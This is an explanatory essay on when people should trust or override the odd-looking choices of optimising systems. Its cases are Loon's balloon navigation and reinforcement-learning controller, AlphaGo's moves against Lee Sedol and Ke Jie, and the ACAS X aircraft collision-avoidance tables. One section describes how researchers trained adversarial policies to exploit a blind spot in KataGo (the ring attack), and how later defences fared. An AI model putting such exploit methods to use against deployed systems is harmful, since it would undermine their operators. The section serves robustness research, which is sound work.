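Salvatore Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, created the navigation system. In *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* (2019), he recalls that people steering the balloons tended to pick the straightest path they could. The software sometimes steered them in zigzags instead, and sometimes a balloon almost reversed before resuming its course. Sailors do something similar, called tacking, to make progress against the wind.

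The first time the team saw this, they overrode the software. They were looking at positions on a map, while the software was also using the forecast winds at every altitude and how they would change. Candido had to study the manoeuvre for a while before he understood it. The first balloon the team allowed to complete it set a flight-time record from Puerto Rico to Peru.

This is good evidence that tacking can work, but weaker evidence that the software tacked at the right times. A record compares one flight with earlier flights in different winds, and Candido gives neither the time nor the margin. A fairer comparison would be to fly two balloons through the same winds, with only one of them tacking.

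In the example above, overriding the detour at the start makes the trip 25 hours longer. Overriding it after ten hours, at the turning point, is worse. If the slow eastward wind also blows there and the engineers switch the balloon to it, the balloon needs 75 hours to travel east and 10 to travel north. With the ten hours already flown, the trip takes 95 hours. An engineer who steps in only when the route looks really bad gets a worse result than either plan would have given.

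Whether the engineers should step in at the start depends on how likely the forecast is to be right. If the plan takes 35 hours when the forecast is right and 75 when it is wrong, letting it run is faster on average as long as the forecast has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. The engineers don't need to be convinced by the plan, because the worst result is a late balloon. If a failed plan were as bad as taking 1,000 hours, they would need to be more than 97% sure of the forecast.

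Besides any effect on travel time, overriding the software limits what people can learn about it. As long as the team stopped every zigzag, they never saw one completed, so experience could not correct their belief that the software was wrong.

A wrong turn could take a balloon into a country that had not given permission to fly over it. Cartographer measured this risk in days of travel, as it did everything else, by starting every cell in a no-fly zone at 100 days from the target. If the risk is treated as an expected value, a 5% chance of drifting into such a zone adds about five days to the estimated travel time, so a balloon would accept a detour of up to five days to avoid it. A separate program took over when a balloon was likely to enter a no-fly zone. *Take Me to Kenya* (Candido, 2020) describes the priorities as safety first and travel time second. The strange routes in Candido's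 2019 account came mainly from the second priority, since he attributes them to maximising navigational efficiency.

### Four balloons over empty ocean

In late 2017 Loon was providing emergency coverage in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Balloons that had finished a round of service normally drifted south-west, crossed South America and looped back. One morning Candido noticed that four of them had stopped south of the island and were circling over a patch of sea with nobody to serve.

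He suspected that someone had given the balloons the wrong task and looked for a configuration error. When he couldn't find one, he studied the forecasts and saw that the winds were due to change within days and would then carry the balloons straight back to Puerto Rico. The software had estimated that waiting would be quicker than going round. The winds changed, and the balloons got back sooner than they would have by the usual route. The team later added algorithms that made balloons loiter more often.

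Candido's check is more informative than the record flight to Peru because he found a reason for the behaviour before he knew the result. He first ruled out the possibility that the software had the wrong objective, then found information he had been missing. But he was using the same forecasts as the software, so he couldn't confirm that the forecasts were right until the wind changed.

He also had days to do this, whereas a pilot who receives a collision warning has seconds. Loon's flight engineers, who watched the fleet around the clock, also had a tool called Oracle, which simulated each balloon's future path many times with random errors added to the forecast. It drew an outline around the places where the balloon might be in a day, two days or a week. An engineer who saw a balloon heading the wrong way could therefore check whether it was likely to come back and how much that depended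 on an exact forecast.

### Figures of eight

Loon originally planned for rings of balloons to circle the globe and take turns over each region. Teller (2017), in *How Project Loons Smart Software Learned to Sail the Winds*, recounts that in early 2016 the team noticed a few balloons lingering in one area and wondered whether they could do this on purpose. From the middle of that year they sent balloons to Peru, and some stayed for up to three months.

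Candido thought a circle was the obvious path for a balloon that has to keep moving but stay near a point. In the first test of the new station-keeping software, the balloon instead flew figures of eight all day. Earlier tests of the phone connection had ended within hours because the balloon drifted off. This time the balloon was still there overnight, and the testers' phones and laptops ran out of battery. Candido was glad he had never programmed it to fly in a circle.

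The aim was to stay near the target and the balloon did, so the confirmation is direct. But it only shows that the figure of eight was better than what Loon had before. For years a family of steering programs called Seeker did almost all of the automated flying. Far from the target, Seeker favours winds that blow towards it. Near the target it favours slow winds, but the balloon often flies past anyway and has to change altitude to find a wind that will bring it back. Candido later linked the figure of eight to this overshooting, so a controller that overshot less would have less need for the pattern.

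Seeker also made moves that brought the balloon no closer to the target. It scored each altitude from roughly 0 to 1 for how useful its wind was, and gave altitudes where the wind was unknown a fixed score, *k*. If *k* is 0.5, a balloon whose best known wind scores 0.4 leaves to explore an unknown altitude, while one whose best known wind scores 0.6 stays where it is. The exploring balloon leaves a usable wind because it might find a better one. That reason holds even when it finds nothing, though the move looks pointless to an observer.

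### Strange behaviour that was wrong

Some of the exploring was wasteful. Alexander and colleagues report that balloons often made long trips to learn about a very small part of the altitude range, so the engineers changed the formula to discourage this. Another steering program searched through possible sequences of moves as though the forecast were exact, so it chose routes that a small change in the wind could ruin.

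Cartographer had a similar weakness on long journeys. Balloons often needed more than a month to reach Kenya, but the main forecast covered only ten days, so the program filled in the rest from past winds. When it used a simple average of all past years, the map could occasionally send balloons in a very wrong direction during unusual weather. On an engineer's screen, this would look much like tacking, because the map would show a falling travel time in both cases.

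Candido's 2019 article describes three strange behaviours, all of which turned out well. He built the system and was writing for the company's blog, so he was more likely to write about odd routes that worked than about ones that failed. His examples show that people can be wrong to distrust an odd route, but not how often they are. Loon recorded when, why and how people overrode the automation so that it could improve the system, and those records would be a better source.

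### A controller that learned in simulation

Engineers designed the maps and rules behind those three episodes. In July 2019 Loon flew a different kind of station-keeping controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Loon built it with a Google AI group in Montreal led by Marc Bellemare, and the two teams published the details in *Nature* in 2020. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the project and its flight tests.

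The controller's objective was to keep a balloon within 50 km of a chosen point for as much time as possible. It learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, using a version of Q-learning (the method from the cliff example) that estimates the whole range of outcomes for each action, not just the average. After training, it needed very little computation to choose an action, which suited a large fleet.

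The simulator needed realistic forecast errors. If it had moved the balloon with the same winds it supplied as the forecast, every forecast would have been perfect and any controller would have looked much better than it was. Loon's engineers therefore used historical wind estimates as the forecast and added random variation to create the "actual" winds.

Loon also put a safety layer around the network that could override the learned policy's commands. The documentation for the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator based on this work, describes this kind of protection against running out of power, flying too low, and letting the pressure inside the balloon get too high or too low. Extreme conditions in the simulator can still cause a critical failure.

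For the first flight test, over Peru, the team flew one balloon with the learned controller and another nearby with StationSeeker, a version of Seeker. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout. This balloon also took a smoother path, although the team had expected a machine-learned path to be rougher. At one point it tacked through a very local wind pattern, a manoeuvre the team had once overridden, and Candido and a colleague took this as a clear sign that the method worked.

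The result from one pair of balloons could have been luck, so Loon ran a longer test over a part of the equatorial Pacific where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Over 39 days, the learned controller flew a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. *How to Drive a Balloon*, a newsletter article, reports a 7 percent gain in time on target. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of their target only about 55 percent of the time on average.

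StationSeeker headed for the centre, often flew past and had to turn back. The learned controller approached the centre less often and drifted within the permitted area. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows a simulated case in which StationSeeker goes straight to the centre and the wind pushes it out of range, while the learned controller stays in range longer by keeping to the edge. The paper also describes learned controllers that descend in the afternoon. Descending requires a pump, which runs on solar power by day and on the battery at night. A balloon that is already low at dusk can change altitude after dark by rising, which uses almost no power.

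Keeping to the edge is a good solution to the stated objective, under which a balloon 49 km away scores the same as one overhead. It is less clear whether this is good for phone users. Alexander and colleagues mention a coverage radius of 30 km, so a balloon could be in range by the 50 km rule while a phone at the target point had no signal from it. This matters less if the users are spread over a wide region. Loon's engineers had intended to measure service as a person in a fixed place would experience it, but never had time.

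### After Loon

Loon moved the learned controller into normal operation, and Candido told Digital Trends that it was helping balloons stay above users in Kenya. The company closed in 2021 because the business was not viable. X published the data from nearly 2,100 flights between August 2011 and May 2021 in *The Loon Collection*. In 2022, Google released the Balloon Learning Environment, open-source software that includes both StationSeeker and the learned controller, so outsiders can compare the two in the same simulated winds without relying on Loon's account.

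Other groups have since trained controllers for cheaper balloons that fly for shorter periods. *Seasonal Station-Keeping* lists two such projects, which stayed within 50 km for 25% and 12.5% of the time in simulation. These figures are hard to compare with Loon's because the balloons and winds differ. Researchers have also gone back to explicit planning. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies a method that uses a model of the balloon and the wind to plan a sequence of moves, and replans as conditions change.

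## Strange moves in Go, right and wrong

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. A Go program can compute exactly how each move will change the board, whereas a balloon planner relies on a wind forecast that can be wrong. But no program can follow every continuation to the end, so Go programs have to estimate who will win from a given position, and that estimate can be wrong.

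### How AlphaGo picked a move

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gave each possible next move a probability. The value network, a value function, predicted the winner from a given position. Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against different versions of itself.

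The search builds a tree of possible continuations. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an online explainer, describes four steps. The program walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches the edge, adds one new position there, gets an estimate for it from the value network, and uses this estimate to update the average for every move along the way. (The 2016 version also played the new position out to the end with quick, rough moves and mixed in the result.) After tens of thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. At each fork on the way down, it follows the move with the highest value of

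Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is its probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that directs the search towards plausible moves it has rarely tried.

AlphaGo's objective was to win, by any margin. Suppose move A wins by half a point with probability 0.99, move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.97, and either move loses by 5 points when it fails. The average margin is about 0.4 points for A and 19 points for B. AlphaGo would choose A because B triples its chance of losing, from 1% to 3%, although someone counting points would see it give up a large lead.

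### Slack moves

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world's top human Go player* (2017) reports that the program held a significant lead for most of the game. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that AlphaGo takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk", according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

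That explains move A, where giving up points makes the win safer, but it doesn't explain all the points AlphaGo gave away. Michael Redmond, a professional player who commentated on AlphaGo's games, often found that when AlphaGo played itself, the winning side let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point in the last 20 moves. These slack moves did not seem to make the win any safer, but they are what an objective that ignores the winning margin would produce. Once several moves win with near certainty, their values of Q are almost equal, and the choice depends on the probabilities the policy network assigns to them and on tiny errors in the estimates. *AlphaGo*, an archive of game records, describes an extreme case in a 2017 game against a team of five professionals. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two, and AlphaGo gave them much more,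 which made no difference because it was so far ahead.

However, final margins are weak evidence of slack play. Players who are far behind usually resign, so the games that reach a final count are mostly close ones anyway. Of the 60 online games that AlphaGo won around New Year 2017, 14 went to a count, and it won those by between 0.5 and 7.5 points.

Slack moves don't matter to a program that only has to win, but they make it a poor tool for studying the endgame. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, has an objective that also counts points. Wu's paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the aim as better analysis of human games and better play in handicap games, where one side starts far behind. The objective is

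utility = (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + c × f((x − x₀) / b)

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The function f is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that flattens at both ends. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days of training.

Suppose f(z) = (2/π) arctan z, which has this shape, with c = 0.4 and an expected margin of 10 points. Move A now scores 0.86 and move B scores 1.05, so B now ranks above A. B would stay ahead until its chance of winning fell below about 89%. A player who cares only about winning would consider choosing B a mistake, so KataGo's objective removes one kind of odd move at the risk of introducing another. This risk is limited because the curve flattens. Winning by 20 points instead of half a point adds 0.24 to the utility, but going from 60 to 80 points above the expected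 margin adds only 0.02, so the program gains little by risking the game for an unlikely, very large win.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of its five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it left a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere, just beneath a single white stone. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes *Wired* magazine's description of the move as completely unexpected in that place at that time.

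AlphaGo placed the stone on the fifth line, even though well over half of a game's points lie within three lines of the edge. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post about the match, describes the move as looking at first like a beginner's mistake that would let White secure the whole right side. But the stone also had influence towards the centre and the top. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply and chose to defend the top. Late in the game, AlphaGo pushed him back two whole rows on the right.

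After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. If the policy network gave it a similar probability, the formula above shows how the search could still find it. Suppose the search has made 40,000 visits to the position, 20,000 of them to a favourite move with a probability of 30%. The favourite's bonus has shrunk to about 0.003c, while an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.02c. The search will try the untried move unless that move's initial estimated value is clearly worse, and will return to it if the value network gives it a high value.

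Nobody watching could confirm that the move was good. The American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. But the midway point of the 211-move game came well after move 37, so his statement is little evidence of AlphaGo's estimate at that move. The move also didn't settle the game, since one expert commentary cited in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Better evidence came three years later in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), where KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

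### Move 78 and the moves that followed

In the fourth game, Lee impressed the commentators with a surprising move 78, a wedge in the centre. Google again put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo then made a mistake on move 79. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". Anyone relying on that number would have believed for eight moves that AlphaGo was winning.

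The mistake may have been avoidable. On the day of the game, a forum user asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) whether the wedge would have worked if AlphaGo had answered one point to the side. Garlock (2016) reported the next day, in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, that Redmond had reviewed the game and was convinced it wouldn't have. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand what had happened.

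AlphaGo then played badly. The forum user wrote that it threw away the remaining possibilities in its position, and it eventually resigned. AlphaGo's objective probably explains such moves. When nearly every continuation loses, a sensible move and a useless one have almost the same chance of winning, as do good and slack moves in a won game. But this doesn't explain the earlier mistake on move 79, when the value network wrongly estimated that AlphaGo was still more likely to win.

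In both games, AlphaGo's estimates favoured AlphaGo when its play was hard to understand. That confidence proved justified in game two but not in game four. The 1 in 10,000 figures don't help either, because they measure how unusual a move is among humans, not how good it is. An overseer in game four would have needed another way to check move 79, and would have had only a few moves to do so. Even after the match, it was unclear whether some odd moves were good. In his match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) described an early move in game five that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea.

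### The ring that strong programs misjudge

Game four showed one large misjudgement. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for misjudgements systematically. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its internal weights. In an ordinary tree search, a program uses its own network to predict both players' moves. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary trained only on its own turns, so that it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

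The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until doing so was safe, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained against the protected KataGo, found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power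 as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Unlike with move 37, an ordinary player watching its games would be right to think that the stronger program was blundering. KataGo's own estimates gave almost no warning. It typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and that figure often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

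One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free stones. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose. Other people used the attack to beat several other strong programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

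### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo versions and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one defence, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

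| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, with more training (December 2023) | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same, with more training (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
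| Nine rounds of attack and defence | final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same version | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same version | same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4% shows, and defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computing power. But each time the researchers trained a new attacker, it beat the defence, usually with another version of the ring. People see these variations as minor and can handle all of them easily. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find them. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders.

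The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how well later networks would resist attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on making such systems reliable, still cites the original win rate of over 97%. It proposes a method that searches for situations a system handles badly without training an attacker. If this worked well in Go, it could reduce the amount of computing needed, which limited Tseng and colleagues.

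### When two engines agree

KataGo's approval of move 37 is reassuring because KataGo is a different and stronger program than AlphaGo. It is less reassuring if the two programs make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all odd moves are good, and an engine approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A move it approves has a 90% chance of being good. If a second engine with the same accuracy and independent errors also approves the move, the chance rises to almost 99%. If the second engine always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 90%, no matter how many such engines agree.

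Strong Go programs have similar but not identical weaknesses. Without further training, the adversary from the KataGo experiments won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players have beaten both with the ring attack. Because the transformer program had the weakness too, Tseng and colleagues suspect the common cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so only meets opponents that play as it does. They don't rule out a problem with deep learning in general.

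KataGo's agreement makes it unlikely that move 37 was a quirk of AlphaGo's network or the result of too short a search. But AlphaGo also learned largely by self-play, so the agreement can't rule out an error that self-play produces in both programs. Nothing suggests that move 37 involves such an error, though similar agreement would have wrongly reassured people about the ring.

Running one engine for longer gives even weaker evidence. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the tension in a position, and checks that the results hardly change as the search grows from 20 positions to 200. This shows the measurement isn't mostly noise, but the check could miss an error in KataGo's network, since KataGo often misjudged the ring even after searching 10 million positions.

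Anyone can replay a lost game and count the result without trusting an engine. Each of the adversary's wins is a counterexample to the claim that KataGo judges such positions correctly. An overseer checking an odd move would therefore learn more from an opponent trained to punish it than from another engine trained like the one that played it. If that opponent fails, the move has passed a harder test but is still unproven. Formal checks would go further, because they can prove that a network behaves properly across a whole range of inputs.

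### What players learned from the machines

Professionals soon copied AlphaGo's moves. SiliconANGLE reports that Ke Jie opened his first game against AlphaGo in 2017 with unconventional moves that AlphaGo had pioneered. 9to5Google quotes Hassabis's comment during the game that Ke was using ideas from AlphaGo's online games that January. This shows that a top player took the moves seriously, but he lost, so the game isn't evidence that they made him stronger. If an engine is used to measure improvement, a player who picks up its bad habits along with its good ones will appear to have improved because of both.

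Pelrine's results avoid this problem because he learned a strategy from a machine's games and then won with it. But the strategy he learned is for beating strong programs, and a human opponent can easily stop it.

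## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots would not trust

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), takes its advice from a table that a computer fills in by minimising expected cost. Pilots are supposed to start acting on advice within five seconds, even if it seems odd, whereas Go players had years to study AlphaGo's odd moves.

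Both systems try to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. When one looks likely, the system issues an advisory, an instruction about vertical speed such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". It may later strengthen the advisory to a faster climb or descent, or issue a reversal, which switches it between climb and descent. An altitude crossing is an advisory that takes the aircraft through the altitude of the other aircraft, the intruder, before the two pass.

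### From hand-written rules to a table of costs

TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to estimate when they will pass and how far apart. If both figures are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then picks the gentlest rate that gives enough. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes many further rules that compensate for sensor errors and for differences in how pilots respond. Engineers can read these rules but can't always explain them. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the justification for some had been lost. The rules are also hard to change. The latest version, 7.1, made only a few changes and took nearly six years, according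 to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, developed much of the system. Kochenderfer (2011) describes a simple early version for two aircraft meeting head-on. Five variables describe a situation: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until they pass, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot will take to act on it. Dividing each variable into steps gives 8.7 million situations.

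The computer starts from the moment of passing, where a vertical gap of less than 100 ft counts as a near collision, and works backwards one second at a time, as in the two-route example. For each situation and each possible advisory, it averages the future penalty over the ways the two aircraft may move. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system estimates the current situation every second, looks up the penalty for each advisory and chooses the advisory with the lowest penalty. Because the sensors are imperfect, each estimate is a weighted set of possible situations, and the system averages each advisory's penalty over them.

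The early version used these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The last figure is a small reward for ending an advisory once the danger is over. Ignoring the smaller figures, an advisory is worth giving if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer says he chose the figures somewhat arbitrarily, while keeping the penalty for an alert small compared with the penalty for a near collision. Without a penalty for alerts, nothing would discourage the system from giving them constantly. In *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, said that a system that alerted all the time, well in advance, would in theory keep aircraft apart perfectly, but nobody could operate with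 it.

In one simulated encounter, the aircraft carrying the system began well above an intruder that was climbing towards its altitude. TCAS advised a climb after 4 seconds, when the gap was 324 ft. Ten seconds later the gap had shrunk to 141 ft, and TCAS reversed to a descent. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend too, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart vertically. The table gave no advisory until 15 seconds into the encounter, when descending had an expected cost of 0.012, doing nothing 0.013 and climbing 0.020. It then advised a descent, which it later strengthened, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart.

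A developer picked that example, but a larger test also favoured the table. In a million simulated head-on encounters, there were 3 near collisions with the table and 169 with TCAS. TCAS also reversed its advice about 20 times as often. But these encounters came from the same model of aircraft motion used to produce the table, and the simulation gave the table perfect sensors. When Kochenderfer switched to encounters modelled on nine months of radar recordings, the table still had fewer near collisions than TCAS, but by a smaller margin.

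### Waiting, and climbing towards the intruder

Some of the table's advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When an intruder is at almost the same altitude, which looks like the most dangerous case, the table may delay its advisory in a way that TCAS doesn't. The delay gives time to see whether the intruder will end up above or below, so the system is less likely to choose a direction it must later reverse.

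The table also sometimes tells a pilot to climb when the intruder is above. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft per minute, which is 25 ft per second, and will pass an intruder in 12 seconds. The intruder is flying level, 100 ft higher. The system can advise the pilot to keep climbing or to descend at 1,500 ft per minute. Assume, as both systems do for a first advisory, that the pilot changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The gap when the aircraft pass then depends on how soon the pilot starts:

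| Delay before the pilot acts | Gap after "descend" | Gap after "climb" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 245 ft | 200 ft |
| 1 second | 195 ft | 200 ft |
| 5 seconds | 5 ft | 200 ft |

During a 5-second delay, the aircraft climbs another 125 ft. It then needs 6 seconds to stop climbing and build up the descent, which leaves it almost exactly at the intruder's altitude. Continuing to climb takes it through that altitude with 8 seconds to spare. A pilot who imagines pushing the nose down at once would be right that descending gives more room, but the table has to account for reaction time.

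Pilots are reluctant to fly towards an aircraft they are trying to avoid, and some may think an advisory to cross its altitude is an error. Crossing can also contradict what air traffic control has told them, since normal procedures rarely make aircraft cross altitudes when they are close horizontally. The spoken warning therefore includes the word "crossing" so that pilots know the manoeuvre is intentional, though it doesn't explain why the manoeuvre is needed.

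### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months making ACAS X safe, less disruptive to normal traffic and acceptable to pilots. They produced nine versions and compared each with TCAS on millions of encounters from the radar-based model and on more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy US airports. After each comparison, they changed the penalties and computed a new table. The penalties covered near collisions, first advisories, and any strengthening, reversal or other change of an advisory. There was also a small reward for ending an alert.

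The first version had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more crossings. The system later reversed many of the crossings when it calculated that crossing was no longer the best choice. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

Each of those reversals may have been justified on its own. Under the 2011 penalties, a reversal is worth making whenever it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point, and ten reversals together are penalised only a tenth as much as one near collision. But in the 2011 model, a pilot takes 3 seconds to begin responding to a reversal, and these came about every 2 seconds. The pilot would usually have received a new order before starting on the last one, so the aircraft could hardly have moved either way, however good each order was when the system gave it.

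One simplification in the 2011 design may have contributed, although Holland and colleagues give no cause. The system picks the advisory that would have the lowest average penalty if all uncertainty about the situation disappeared one second later, so it does not account for the chance that the next noisy measurement will require another change.

To fix the problem, the team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite, so that the system could reverse only once per encounter. They also adjusted the penalties to encourage crossings only when the aircraft were closing quickly in altitude. They judged the remaining reversals acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. If the intruder had not manoeuvred, the system should have chosen a better first advisory.

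The ninth version compared with TCAS as follows:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near collision | 59% lower |
| All advisories | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Advisories to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 68% or 65% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthenings | 6% more |

Two rows have two figures because the paper's discussion and summary table differ. The discussion gives 50% for advisories and 68% for reversals, while the summary table gives 59% and 65%. They also give different reductions, 55% and 71%, for advisories between aircraft meant to pass 1,000 ft apart. The discrepancies don't affect the direction of any result. Strengthenings rose because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that seems safe and strengthens it if the gap keeps shrinking.

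The safety figure is a risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, there would be 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. About 8 of those 15 would be new ones caused by the advice. So although some advisories make matters worse, a pilot who suspects that one is doing so is wrong most of the time.

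### Whether acceptable advice is less safe

If the planner finds the true optimum, its model is right and pilots obey, then a table that minimises only near collisions produces the fewest possible. Penalising reversals or forbidding some of them, to make the advice more acceptable to pilots, can therefore leave that number unchanged or raise it, but cannot lower it.

All three conditions fail in practice. The encounter with ten reversals shows that the planner fell short of the optimum, and the ban probably improved safety in that case. Holland and colleagues say that their improvements didn't compromise safety, and that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS. But they give a risk ratio only for the last version, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning made the system less safe than the first version. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported risk ratios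 of 4.8% for ACAS X and 9.0% for TCAS. Those figures don't answer the question either, because the TCAS figure is so different from the later 3.60% that the test conditions must have changed.

Obedience may matter more than any of this. Both risk ratios assume the standard pilot, who follows every advisory. Suppose instead that pilots follow only a fraction *f* of them, and that an ignored advisory leaves the danger as it would have been with no system. Then

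actual risk ratio = f × (risk ratio when followed) + (1 − f)

If pilots follow 80% of advisories, the result is 22.9% for TCAS and 21.2% for ACAS X. The ignored advisories account for 20 percentage points of each figure. If odd advice lowered compliance with ACAS X from 80% to 78%, ACAS X would lose its advantage over TCAS.

This calculation probably exaggerates the harm from ignored advisories, because some pilots ignore them when they can see the other aircraft is no threat. It also understates the harm when a pilot does the opposite of what the system advises. Even so, a designer should give up a little theoretical safety for advice that pilots will follow, because the difference between the two tables is so small compared with the effect of disobedience. The case for doing this is weaker where training could change what pilots accept, since the cost table then reflects a reluctance that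 may not last.

Designers can also include pilots' disobedience in the model. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that a table computed for pilots who always respond the same way can be less safe when they don't, and they compute one for pilots whose response is uncertain. If the model assumed that pilots were less likely to follow crossing advisories, the optimiser would avoid these advisories where disobedience mattered and still use them where nothing else worked. A fixed penalty can't distinguish those cases. But somebody would first have to measure how often pilots refuse each kind of advisory.

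### Five seconds to respond

A collision advisory typically comes about 30 seconds before the aircraft would pass each other. The systems are designed for pilots who start to respond 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after one that strengthens or reverses it. Pilots can check the advice against a traffic display and the view from the window, but they have no time to work out why the system recommends one direction over another.

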